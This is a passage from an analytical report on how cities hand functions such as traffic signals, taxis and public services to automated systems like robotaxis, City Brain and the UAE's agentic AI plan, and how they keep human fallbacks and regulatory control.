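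These studies are most relevant to city staff who look for the same problems as software, such as inspectors who search road images for cracks. The Polish result suggests testing these inspectors regularly on images without the software's markings. It is less relevant to former taxi drivers, because the doctors still performed colonoscopies throughout, while a former taxi driver may not have carried a passenger for years. Many former taxi drivers will still drive their own cars, though.

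### Evidence from pilots and remote staff

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last much better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers recorded significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

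The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but their mental skills had declined more. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues found that how well pilots retain these skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation.

By analogy, a signal engineer may remember which commands change the lights but lose her sense of how a queue at one junction will affect the next. A drill that only checks whether she can switch to manual control would miss this. The comparison is limited because 16 pilots are a small sample and airlines require far more regular training than most city departments do.

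The evidence about remote staff is mostly by analogy. Axios' *Future of Mobility* compares robotaxi monitors with military drone operators, who can become bored when little is happening and overwhelmed when managing many aircraft. It reports that no regulations govern the qualifications of remote operators for self-driving cars, and that Waymo retrains its assistants every six months.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet screen applies only partly to Waymo's assistants, because they answer requests. Her point about practice may apply more strongly, because Waymo set out to remove many routine confirmations after the San Francisco blackout. That will leave its assistants with fewer easy cases and a larger proportion of hard ones. The assistants are also not a reserve of taxi drivers, since their job is to give advice.

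Safety drivers do have to watch, and the Tempe crash showed how badly this can fail. Uber began a service in London on 3 September 2026 with 15 self-driving cars, using technology from the British company Wayve and a safety driver in each car. A car and its supervisor may perform better together while the supervisor's own driving gets worse, according to an article from Bangor University. A falling crash rate would not reveal that decline, so the company would have to test the supervisors separately.

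### Must anyone keep the old skills?

People have abandoned many skills without regret. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026) includes lifts without attendants among early examples of driverless transport. No city trains lift attendants in case the automatic controls fail. Paying thousands of people to stay ready for a job that machines do better could be as wasteful as training lift attendants.

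The comparison works for lifts because the fallback doesn't need an attendant. If a lift breaks down, most people can take the stairs while a technician repairs it. Bainbridge similarly recommended that industrial processes shut down automatically where stopping them was simple and cheap, so that no skilled operator was needed to rescue them. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do.

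A city can apply this test by asking who or what would do the work on the first day without the system. If adaptive signals fail, a fixed timetable can run many junctions, so few people need to know how to time the lights by hand. If ambulance dispatch software fails, someone must still answer the calls and choose the crews, so the city needs trained dispatchers. Taxis fall between these two cases, because many passengers can take a bus, but a wheelchair user leaving hospital at night may need a driver.

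Another robotaxi fleet could also be the fallback. Smith and Wansley note that if hackers forced one company to ground its cars, a competitor could carry the stranded passengers, especially if it used different security measures. This would keep the service running but would not maintain any human skill.

A second fleet helps only if it has spare cars and does not fail at the same time. Suppose one company in the example carries 50,000 of the robotaxi trips and another carries 30,000. If the larger fleet stops, the smaller one has to carry 80,000 trips, nearly three times its usual number. A power cut or a mobile network failure could stop both. The objection therefore holds for skills that no fallback uses, but it doesn't justify losing the people a fallback still depends on.

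### Collingridge's dilemma

A city has to decide how much of its fallback to keep before knowing whether it will need it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

In the taxi example, when robotaxis carry 20% of trips, the remaining drivers can cover a withdrawal by each taking a few extra trips, but the city has little evidence of how a large fleet affects its streets and labour market. At 80%, the city has years of evidence but is 4,000 drivers short of the number it would need to replace the robotaxis.

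Smith and Wansley think regulators have a good opportunity now. All driverless cars so far belong to fleets, and a few companies can follow complicated rules more easily than millions of car owners can. They expect new rules to become harder to impose as robotaxis grow more popular, and cite Uber, which established itself before governments could enforce the old rules or write new ones.

Early rules also have risks. For example, a law requiring a human driver in every robotaxi would preserve driving skills, but it would eliminate the savings in wages and perhaps some of the improvement in safety.

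Collingridge favoured choices that people could easily correct later, since they could not expect to predict the effects. A city can do this by agreeing on a trigger in advance. It might fund reserve drivers once a robotaxi withdrawal would require each remaining driver to make more than 30 trips a day. In the example, that happens when robotaxis make a third of all trips. To apply the rule, the city needs only an up-to-date count of trips and drivers, not a forecast of whether the fleet will ever fail.

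### Plans for emergencies

In December 2024 the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024) advised the US Department of Transportation to study several of these problems. Smith was its vice-chair, and its members included Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive. As well as calling for a study of how lost skills or labour could affect evacuations, the committee recommended that the department should:

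- consider the minimum human abilities needed to supervise or perform a task, and ways to help people keep them
- assess whether dependence on AI could make transport more vulnerable to disruption
- discuss "break-the-glass" plans, which people prepare in advance for use in an emergency

The committee argued for acting while systems work well because people can forget that a machine is fallible when it rarely fails. If it has worked 99 times, few people will expect a disaster on the hundredth, or perhaps even recognise one. A year before the San Francisco blackout, the committee also recorded reports of driverless cars that struggled at broken traffic lights when a power cut or heavy phone use slowed their contact with remote staff.

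These recommendations mostly call for studies and discussion. They don't specify how many drivers a city should keep or how quickly it should restore a service, so a department could follow them all and still have no fallback.

Smith and Wansley have called for companies, regulators and local officials to plan together and in more specific terms. Smith lists the conditions they want plans to cover: drastic changes on the roads, lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, streets blocked by automated vehicles, and mass dependence on those vehicles. In his Senate testimony, Smith said local officials wanted to know whether companies had realistic plans for a disaster that cut communications and required a quick evacuation.

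*Regulating Robotaxis* also proposes that robotaxi companies should at some point have to keep enough capacity, individually or together, to meet demand in an emergency. This would help if a wildfire forced a district to evacuate and the cars still worked, but not if the cars themselves were the problem.

Some of Smith and Wansley's other hopes could weaken the fallback. They would like robotaxis to reduce the need for private cars and to replace little-used public transport routes, so that cities can spend more on busy ones. There are good reasons for both, but households without a car and districts without a bus would have fewer alternatives if the fleet stopped. *Leveraging Robotaxis to Support Transit Riders in Emergencies* (Ghaffar, Yu and Hyland, 2025) examines the reverse case, in which robotaxis help public transport passengers. Either service can back up the other only if it is still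 running and has spare capacity.

### Drills, reserves, manual modes and exit clauses

Drills are the best way to test a fallback because they measure the time and the share directly. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses. Engineers could run one district's traffic signals by hand for a morning each month and record how long traffic takes to recover.

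A drill that withdraws robotaxis increases the risk of injury crashes. Suppose it replaces 8,000 five-mile robotaxi trips, or 40,000 miles, with trips in human-driven cars. According to Waymo's published rates, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its robotaxis, so the drill would cause about 0.12 extra injury crashes, or one for every eight drills. A city could reduce this risk by learning from interruptions that happen anyway. When Waymo pauses its service for a storm, officials could count how many passengers take buses, find taxis or stay at home.

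Reserve staff shorten the recovery, but they need regular practice, ideally by doing the real job. A city could pay some human drivers to work every day, perhaps on trips for passengers who need help getting in and out. This would cost more than the annual payment in the example, but the city would know that the drivers were available and could still do the work.

Manual modes help only if the equipment allows them and staff know how to use them. Bainbridge supported showing the most important information on displays wired directly to the plant, because an emergency might disable the computer screens. A traffic control room could similarly keep a way to switch junctions to fixed timetables without relying on the adaptive software. Staff may welcome the chance to practise manual control. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers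 were present.

Exit clauses let a city leave a contract or require a supplier to keep working during a handover. The notice period should match the time needed to restore a human service. If recruiting drivers takes 20 weeks and the supplier can leave after 30 days, the city faces about 16 weeks of reduced service. Smith and Wansley propose a similar protection for passengers, who could cancel a robotaxi subscription at any time and get a refund for the unused part.

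A city needs a contract with the operator to have an exit clause, and most robotaxi companies carry passengers under a state permit instead. A city has more influence when it buys the service. This might happen in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo has announced plans to operate public transport. Even with a contract, an exit clause can't keep a bankrupt company's cars running. To take over the service, the city would still need drivers and vehicles, and it would need a recent drill to know how soon they could start.

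## How delegation spreads from one city function to others

A city can keep a fallback for each task it delegates and still find the number of delegated tasks growing. This can happen because:

- the city removes human checks that slow a service down
- operators or cities compete on cost
- existing sensors and data make the next function cheap to add
- officials redesign roads, rules or contracts around a system
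- the people who could have done the work instead leave.

Evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Much of it comes from traffic signals and from City Brain, a platform that the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched in Hangzhou in 2016.

### How adaptive traffic signals work

In the 1980s, traffic police in Jiaxing, a city in eastern China, switched the traffic lights by hand. Chen Xiaohong, an officer for 36 years, told 浙江法制报 (2021), a legal affairs newspaper, that they turned a switch like the one on an old electric fan and gave a green light to whichever car was coming. In the 1990s, timers replaced manual switching. Officers later used a stopwatch and a hand counter to work out better timings.

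An adaptive signal counts traffic itself and keeps revising the timings. Suppose a junction's full cycle lasts 90 seconds, of which 10 go to amber and all-red phases. If detectors find 30 cars waiting on the main road and 10 on the side road, the software could divide the other 80 seconds in proportion, into 60 and 20. If the side-road queue fell to 5 cars, the same rule would give that road about 11 seconds (80 × 5 ÷ 35). But pedestrians cross the main road during the side road's green light and may need 20 seconds. If an engineer has set that as the minimum green time, the split stays at 60 and 20.

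The software can also coordinate the lights at different junctions. If two junctions are 300 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, the second light should turn green about 22 seconds after the first, so that a group of cars passes both without stopping. Jiaxing tried such a "green wave" at seven junctions around 2002. Drivers found that if they met a red light at the first junction, they kept meeting red lights.

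Engineers typically still decide which directions must never have a green light at the same time, how short or long a green light may be, and whether the signals should aim for fewer stops or faster buses. They override the signal software when it lacks information or is set to the wrong aim, such as after a crash, during roadworks or when a detector breaks.

An override becomes harder to use well as the software coordinates a larger area. In Beijing's Tongzhou District, traffic signals adapt junction by junction at quiet times and form green waves as traffic builds. At peak hours they coordinate a whole region and divert traffic around its edge, according to ITU's *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light*. When a junction adapts on its own, an engineer can easily see why the side road got 20 seconds of green. Under regional control, a long red light may be holding cars back from a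 queue two kilometres away, so she can't judge it from that junction's camera.

Some cities still leave decisions about signal timing to engineers. Google's Green Light suggests timings to local traffic engineers, and those in Seattle tried it at five intersections, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* Other places have too many signals for people to examine each one. Shanghai's Pudong district had 74 signalled junctions in 1993 and 3,644 by 2020, when two police officers and two other staff could cover the signals at its key points, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020). If those four people divided all the district's junctions among themselves and spent a minute on each, they would need about 15 hours.

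In Shanghai, traffic monitoring covers far more intersections than newer AI control does. *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that the police system monitors traffic and diagnoses problems at 33,000 intersections. In January 2026, the police said their congestion model was in use at 360 intersections, about 1% of the number they monitor, and had raised average speeds by 12.9% (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle*, 2026).

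### City Brain from 2016

Hangzhou asked Alibaba for help with its traffic in April 2016, and City Brain started that October. The most detailed outside account is *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020), which includes interviews with 11 company executives, five city officials and two taxi drivers during visits in 2018. The first version of City Brain timed traffic lights using data from cameras and sensors, and could give an emergency vehicle a run of green lights.

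By 2018 the platform covered three districts totalling 420 square kilometres. It was connected to 1,300 traffic lights, at about a quarter of the crossroads there, and to 3,500 cameras, and it sent alerts to 200 traffic officers. The city was soon using it to warn of damaged infrastructure and predict bad weather, according to China Services Info. A version announced in 2020 was meant to model typhoons and epidemics and suggest responses.

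By the end of 2018, 15 other Chinese cities and Kuala Lumpur had adopted City Brain. Malaysian authorities restricted their version to traffic, urban planning and the environment, so a city can buy such a platform without accepting every function. Hong Kong's government announced plans for its own "AI City Brain" in September 2026.

The name suggests one mind running a city, but the platform's authority varies widely by task.

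| Task | What City Brain reportedly does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic lights | Changes the timings in real time | Set the requirements |
| Clearing a route for an ambulance | Gives it green lights | Drive the ambulance |
| Sending police to an incident | Alerts officers by phone, with no dispatcher | Go to the scene and deal with it |
| Detecting traffic violations | Identifies the incident and the vehicle | Unclear whether anyone checks each penalty |
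| Buses and taxis | Adjusts bus frequencies and controls taxi dispatch, by Alibaba's account | Unclear who approves the changes |
| Typhoons and epidemics | Models what may happen and suggests responses | Decide on most of the response |

The bus and taxi claims come from *City Brain*, Alibaba Cloud's promotional page for the product. Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, wrote in *Urban Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that researchers still needed to establish what kinds of decisions city brains have the power to make.

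### Did it work, and what do critics say?

Alibaba reported that City Brain had raised average speeds in Hangzhou by 15.3% and cut peak-hour congestion by 9.2%. The city also fell from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities, which Alibaba credits to City Brain, according to CNN (2019). But a city's rank can also fall because traffic gets worse elsewhere or because the city opens a metro line.

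Caprotti and Liu point out that Alibaba judged success over days or weeks and mostly by technical measures, leaving out wider economic and social effects. No independent study appears to isolate City Brain's effect on traffic. *Could a Smart City Ameliorate Urban Traffic Congestion?* (2020) compares Chinese cities using a national pilot programme, but that programme combines many technologies. Better timing plausibly shortened queues in Hangzhou, but nobody outside the project has shown by how much.

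One criticism of City Brain concerns surveillance. Shen reported in *Alibaba's cloud system helps Chinese police watch the roads with surveillance cameras* that Hangzhou's police use the platform with street cameras and facial recognition. City Brain was reporting more than 2,500 incidents a day with a claimed accuracy of 95%. If that means one report in 20 is wrong, the system would make about 125 mistakes a day.

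One taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu that if a camera caught someone walking around his car at the wrong moment, the system might mistakenly classify him as discourteous, and he would lose three licence points and 100 yuan. Shi Lidong, a law scholar at Soochow University, argued in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* (2022) that automated policing had come to dominate officials as well as citizens. He wants the law and the technology to provide for human intervention.

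Other critics object to the cost, which can reach hundreds of millions of yuan and is hard to justify in a smaller city. Hangzhou paid mostly from its own infrastructure budget and chose Alibaba as its only vendor, according to Econ Standard. Caprotti and Liu found a wider network that included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. They also found that seven transport department employees had helped design the system, and that their leader insisted the software serve the department's demands.

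Hangzhou therefore had real influence over what Alibaba built, but this doesn't show that it could change supplier. Caprotti and Liu note that companies have more technical knowledge than city governments, and a department that can specify a system may still be unable to maintain it.

### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans to delegate public administration. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years. He promised "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office. Agentic AI is software that carries out a task with several steps, such as checking an application and issuing a permit, without a person directing each step.

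Preparations for the plan have since begun. Sheikh Mohammed reviewed its progress on 12 May, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The cabinet has approved a list of federal services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 employees, the Dubai Media Office reported. Al Hammadi wrote in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that officials were still building the technology and data infrastructure. On 9 August, more than 100 officials met to launch the project's strategic work, according to Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026).

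None of these steps shows that an agent is already deciding cases by itself. The plan also covers the federal government, not how Dubai or Abu Dhabi is run as a city.

Even if the country meets its target, "50%" could mean very different things. A ministry that handed over five of its ten services would delegate 95% of its cases if those five received 95,000 of its 100,000 applications a year. The agents' authority is also unclear. Noqta gives the project's principle as "human leads, AI enables", which could describe an official who approves each permit or one who only sets the rules.

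### Evidence for the five mechanisms

Hangzhou removed a human check from its police alerts to speed them up. A dispatcher takes time, but she might notice that three alerts concern the same crash, or that the nearest officer is dealing with something more serious. Waymo reduced confirmations at dark traffic lights for similar reasons. Shanghai's traffic police also list less interference from "human factors" among the benefits of automatic enforcement in *用户需求书*, a procurement document for a 2026 upgrade. The document describes the benefits they hope for and doesn't report the upgrade's results.

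There is also good evidence that shared sensors make new functions easier to add. Cameras that help time traffic lights, for example, can also record violations. Hangzhou planned to use data from 26 urban management systems, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018).

Reusing equipment for a second function saves money. In a hypothetical city, 3,500 cameras cost $2,000 each, so the city has to justify spending $7 million on the first function. If software that finds illegally parked cars then costs $300,000, the city has to justify only that amount. It might never have bought the cameras for parking enforcement, but once it has them, the software looks cheap.

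A function can be cheap to add without giving the software authority to act. UN-Habitat (2026) describes data as a resource comparable to land and energy, and claims that computing can help cities use less power and water. This claim about efficiency does not show that City Brain can cut off a district's electricity or close a water main without a person's approval.

Most of the evidence for competition concerns prestige and contracts. An official in Hangzhou's data bureau told Caprotti and Liu that the city was competing with Guangzhou to become China's model smart city. A transport official said more than 70 mayors had visited his department. The Emirates have created similar pressure inside government by assessing federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI, according to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026). An agency judged on speed has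 a reason to delegate a task before testing the fallback. Pudong's four-person signal team shows how much labour automation can save, but none of these cases shows a city delegating a task because a rival had cut its costs.

There is little evidence that losing a workforce leads a city to delegate more. When Chen asked new officers in Jiaxing how people had controlled the lights in the 1980s, they didn't know. Losing that knowledge is probably harmless, but a city that had lost its ambulance dispatchers might have to buy another automated system when the first one failed. The Emirates' training programme suggests that the government expects to retrain many employees, but learning to supervise agents doesn't keep people in practice at deciding cases themselves.

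Cities have also redesigned institutions and streets around their systems. Hangzhou set up a Bureau of Data Resource in 2017 to standardise how it used data from platforms such as City Brain. Masdar City, a planned settlement in Abu Dhabi, built a separate level for driverless pods beneath its pedestrian streets.

The pods followed sensors in the ground and could not detect anything else. When Cugurullo asked a manager what would happen if he walked in front of one, the manager replied, "The PRT [personal rapid transit] would run over you." Walls and barriers therefore had to keep everyone out. The developer later stopped expanding the system, leaving it in about a tenth of the city, and turned to autonomous vehicles on ordinary roads. Infrastructure built for a system can make that system hard to remove, but here the expense of special roads may also have limited its spread.

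### Cugurullo's move from automation to autonomy

Cugurullo uses Masdar City to distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated machine repeats what engineers decided beforehand, as the pods did, while an autonomous one gathers information about its surroundings, interprets it, copes with gaps in it and chooses an action without supervision. His example of autonomy is the Autonom, a driverless vehicle made by the French company Navya that uses cameras and laser sensors to drive among pedestrians and other traffic. Masdar City introduced it about ten years after the pods.

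Delegation can speed up when vehicles no longer need their own track. The pods could go only where someone had built a walled track, so each extension was a visible construction project. The operator of a vehicle that can handle ordinary streets may be able to expand the service with new software and a revised permit.

Cugurullo extends the argument to robots and city brains. If enough of them took over people's work, the result would be an "autonomous city" that could run without human input. In *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (2023), he and five colleagues contrast the autonomous city with the smart city, where officials get information from a dashboard but make the decisions themselves. They call autonomy a zero-sum game, meaning that someone else loses autonomy when a machine gains it. More recently, Cugurullo and Palmini have argued that the change affects what a city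 fundamentally is.

The account is useful for describing a direction, but there are several objections to it:

- The evidence for full autonomy is weak. Cugurullo relies on Navya's own material for the claim that the Autonom chooses its route unsupervised.
- Two categories are too few. An adaptive signal chooses its timings within limits that an engineer set. Cugurullo and colleagues also count predictive policing as AI that makes decisions, though they acknowledge that police officers interpret its output and act on it.
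- Autonomy isn't always zero-sum. A blind passenger who can travel alone in a robotaxi gains independence, and nobody need lose any. The description fits a dispatcher better if the software takes over her decisions.
- Describing a city as a thinking creature can hide the people who run it. An essay in Real Life criticises companies and commentators for treating the smart city as an agent beyond human understanding, though it isn't specifically a reply to Cugurullo.

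Cugurullo's own findings support the last objection. Masdar's state-owned developer chose which technologies to test partly based on what it could sell, and he argues that the project helps preserve the ruling family's power. A city can therefore delegate its driving while the same few people keep control of its government. He and his colleagues also accept that urban AI never becomes fully independent of humans, because it learns from records of what people did. They consider it an open question whether an autonomous city will ever emerge.

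### From the power supply to the ambulance

A city could delegate ten functions separately and still be able to take each one back without disturbing the rest. Delegation becomes connected when one system needs another's output to work, and no person stands between them who can notice an error or supply a substitute. Consider a city that has delegated its power distribution, traffic signals, taxis and ambulance dispatch:

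1. To prevent a wider blackout, the software that balances the grid cuts power to one district.
2. The district's traffic signals go dark when their batteries run out.
3. Robotaxis slow down at the dark junctions. Some stop and wait for remote assistants, blocking the street.
4. The dispatch software expects normal traffic and sends an ambulance down that street.
5. An electrical repair crew gets stuck in the same traffic, so the power stays off for longer.

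Most of these links appeared in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. But a fire, not software, had cut the power, and human dispatchers could still phone Waymo.

Connections between systems greatly increase the risk that they all fail together. Suppose that each of the four systems fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all four will fail on the same day only once in 100 million days (0.01⁴). If the other three can't work without mains power, all four will fail on at least one day in 100, a million times as often. If batteries kept the signals, the second link in the chain, working through nine power cuts in ten, all four would fail together on about one day in 1,000.

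Connected failures can also leave a city without enough backup staff. A city may plan for police officers to clear stopped robotaxis, escort ambulances and direct traffic when signals fail. These plans work if the problems occur on different days, but connected failures may require the same officers at the same time. In 2018, Hangzhou had 1,300 traffic lights and 200 officers linked to City Brain, enough to cover about 15% of the lights with one officer at each set. The officers also received their alerts from the platform that timed the lights, so a fault in it could have disabled the signals and delayed the officers needed to replace them, unless they had radios or another way to receive instructions.

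A city can break such chains without giving up the systems. It can store a fixed timetable in each roadside signal cabinet, give dispatchers a radio channel that does not rely on the platform, and test what still works when the power is off. But someone must first notice that the chain exists. An energy company may have automated the grid, the traffic department the signals, and the ambulance service its dispatching, while a state agency allowed the robotaxis. Each may have checked its own system carefully, but none may have been responsible for checking all four together.

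## Who may permit, limit or stop a handover

In the United States, different levels of government share control over how much of the driving in a city may be automated. A federal agency regulates the vehicles, and states decide who may operate them. City governments run the kerbs and traffic signals but often have no say over the fleets that use them. To compare these arrangements with those elsewhere, it helps to ask who approves an expansion, what evidence they require, who must be able to intervene during a trip, and who can withdraw permission.

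### Federal, state and city powers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can investigate defects and order recalls. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption, because many of the standards assume a human driver.

None of these standards tests how well the software drives. NHTSA began work on a standard for this in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Until it finishes, federal oversight of the driving itself relies mostly on companies reporting crashes and NHTSA asking questions afterward. Those questions contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, a count that includes driver-assistance systems.

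States control access to the road. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which must separately approve paid rides, allowed them in San Diego in August 2026.

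San Diego had no vote on the expansion of driverless cars, which its transit board opposed unless cities gained some oversight, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). When a Waymo backed through the crossing gates of a trolley line on 16 November, the transit agency could investigate the incident and report it to the DMV, but it couldn't restrict the cars. SFMTA's *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy* explains that San Francisco can't limit the size or area of a fleet either.

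States have good reasons to judge driving software. Robotaxi trips cross city boundaries, and a small city can't afford the engineers to evaluate the software itself. These reasons are weaker when a robotaxi blocks a fire station or tram line, because city staff usually know more about such problems than the state does.

### What California requires

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The company must also meet stricter requirements for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change, according to Inside Global Tech.

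The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about a one in six chance of an injury crash in 50,000 miles. A system three times as dangerous would still have a better than even chance of driving that distance without an injury crash. The decision therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case.

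California's rules on remote operators mainly concern emergencies. Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, requires driverless-car companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. Each car must have a voice link to a remote operator who can immobilise or move it when an official directs. Officials can also send an electronic message closing an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

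The DMV's rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. This addresses a real failure, since one San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's line during the December 2025 blackout. But the rules don't appear to limit how many cars one remote assistant may serve, so a company that usually meets the deadline could still miss it in another blackout.

Closing an area electronically has limits too. San Francisco had a geofence, a digital boundary, in place for the fireworks on 4 July, and dozens of cars still got stuck. A car that receives a message to leave can't do so if traffic is blocking it.

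California police may now cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. City officers can therefore formally record a violation, but only the state can act on the company's permit.

### How Cruise lost its permits

California's withdrawal of Cruise's permits in 2023 shows that a state can stop a large operator quickly. That August, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. About a week later, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

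On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safer way to reach a minimal risk condition, but a rule requiring cars to leave the traffic lane needs an exception for a car that has just hit someone.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It judged the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not at first seen video of the dragging. The company disputed this, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

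The withdrawal worked because the DMV had clear authority and could use it immediately. It also caused little disruption in the city, because residents could still take human-driven taxis, buses or a Waymo. The weak point was the DMV's access to information. Without the full video, the DMV would have been judging a crash in which the car seemed to stop promptly after hitting someone whom another driver had thrown in front of it.

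Suspending Waymo today would affect many more people. Robotaxi trips in San Francisco grew from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025).

### A partial ban in November 2026

California's next major intervention applied only to freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the DMV called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

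Waymo continued to serve surface streets, so most passengers could still travel. It also suspended its freeway service in other states. To end the ban, the company must show that it has corrected the faults and that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo had paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the fault, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and those fixes. The DMV imposed the ban within a week, but the ban shows that the regulator had accepted a repair that didn't fully work.

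### Two letters in July 2026

Four days after the fireworks jam, Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". He told companies to concentrate on fixing the problem and promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month. He threatened enforcement but set no test for the cars to pass and no deadline for passing one.

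San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary later in July. He had championed the industry, and he still had little power to regulate it, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) points out. He asked the state to require four things of robotaxi companies before they deploy at scale:

- They can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes.
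- They can change routes and service in real time during an emergency.
- They share live operating data with local agencies.
- They prove through testing that their cars can cope with large surges in traffic and demand.

These tests address failures that a crash rate doesn't measure, but published accounts of the proposal don't give pass marks. "Quickly" should be defined as a specific time, especially given the delays on one night. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reported that some removals took three or four hours because the tow trucks were stuck in the same jam. A company can't rehearse a crowd of 100,000 on real streets, so it would have to combine simulation with smaller exercises, and the state would have to decide how far to trust the simulation.

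Both letters had some effect, though neither seems to have produced a binding test by late November. On 28 July Kevin Mullin, who represents part of San Francisco in Congress, announced a bill on robotaxis in emergencies that would require emergency hotlines, geofencing and enforceable performance standards. Lurie and the fire chief support it, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026).

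Two days later NHTSA announced a package that tightened federal policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the agency began preparing guidance on emergency responders and remote assistance. It also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, under terms the agency can change as the technology develops. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. A single national rule would save companies from meeting dozens of different ones, but depending on its wording, it might weaken the state powers that stopped Cruise.

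In California, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego and elsewhere the month after Lurie wrote.

### The Minneapolis monitor

Minneapolis tried to write its own rule on 1 October 2026, when the city council voted 7–6 for an ordinance called Workers Drive Minneapolis. State legislators had failed to agree on a law that spring, and Waymo had been testing its cars in the city since November 2025 with people behind the wheel.

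The ordinance would require every robotaxi company to have a city licence and a human monitor in the driver's seat of each car. Monitors would need a driving licence and immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and companies would have to pay them at least the minimum wage. The ordinance would take effect in October 2027. No other US city has such a rule. The ordinance would have excluded cars without a steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab.

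Supporters cited labour and safety. Robin Wonsley, who co-authored the ordinance, wanted to protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. She and other supporters stressed that many of the drivers were immigrants with families in the city. Supporters also worried about how the cars would behave in traffic, and argued that the year's delay would leave time to study and amend the rules. Wonsley denied that the ordinance was a ban and called it a starting point that would keep rideshare and robotaxi companies competing on equal terms.

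Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. In his letter, quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he called it a "backdoor ban" and gave several reasons:

- Disabled residents had told the council that human drivers cancelled rides because of a wheelchair or service animal.
- Some passengers feared assault by a driver, and some parents wanted driverless rides for their children.
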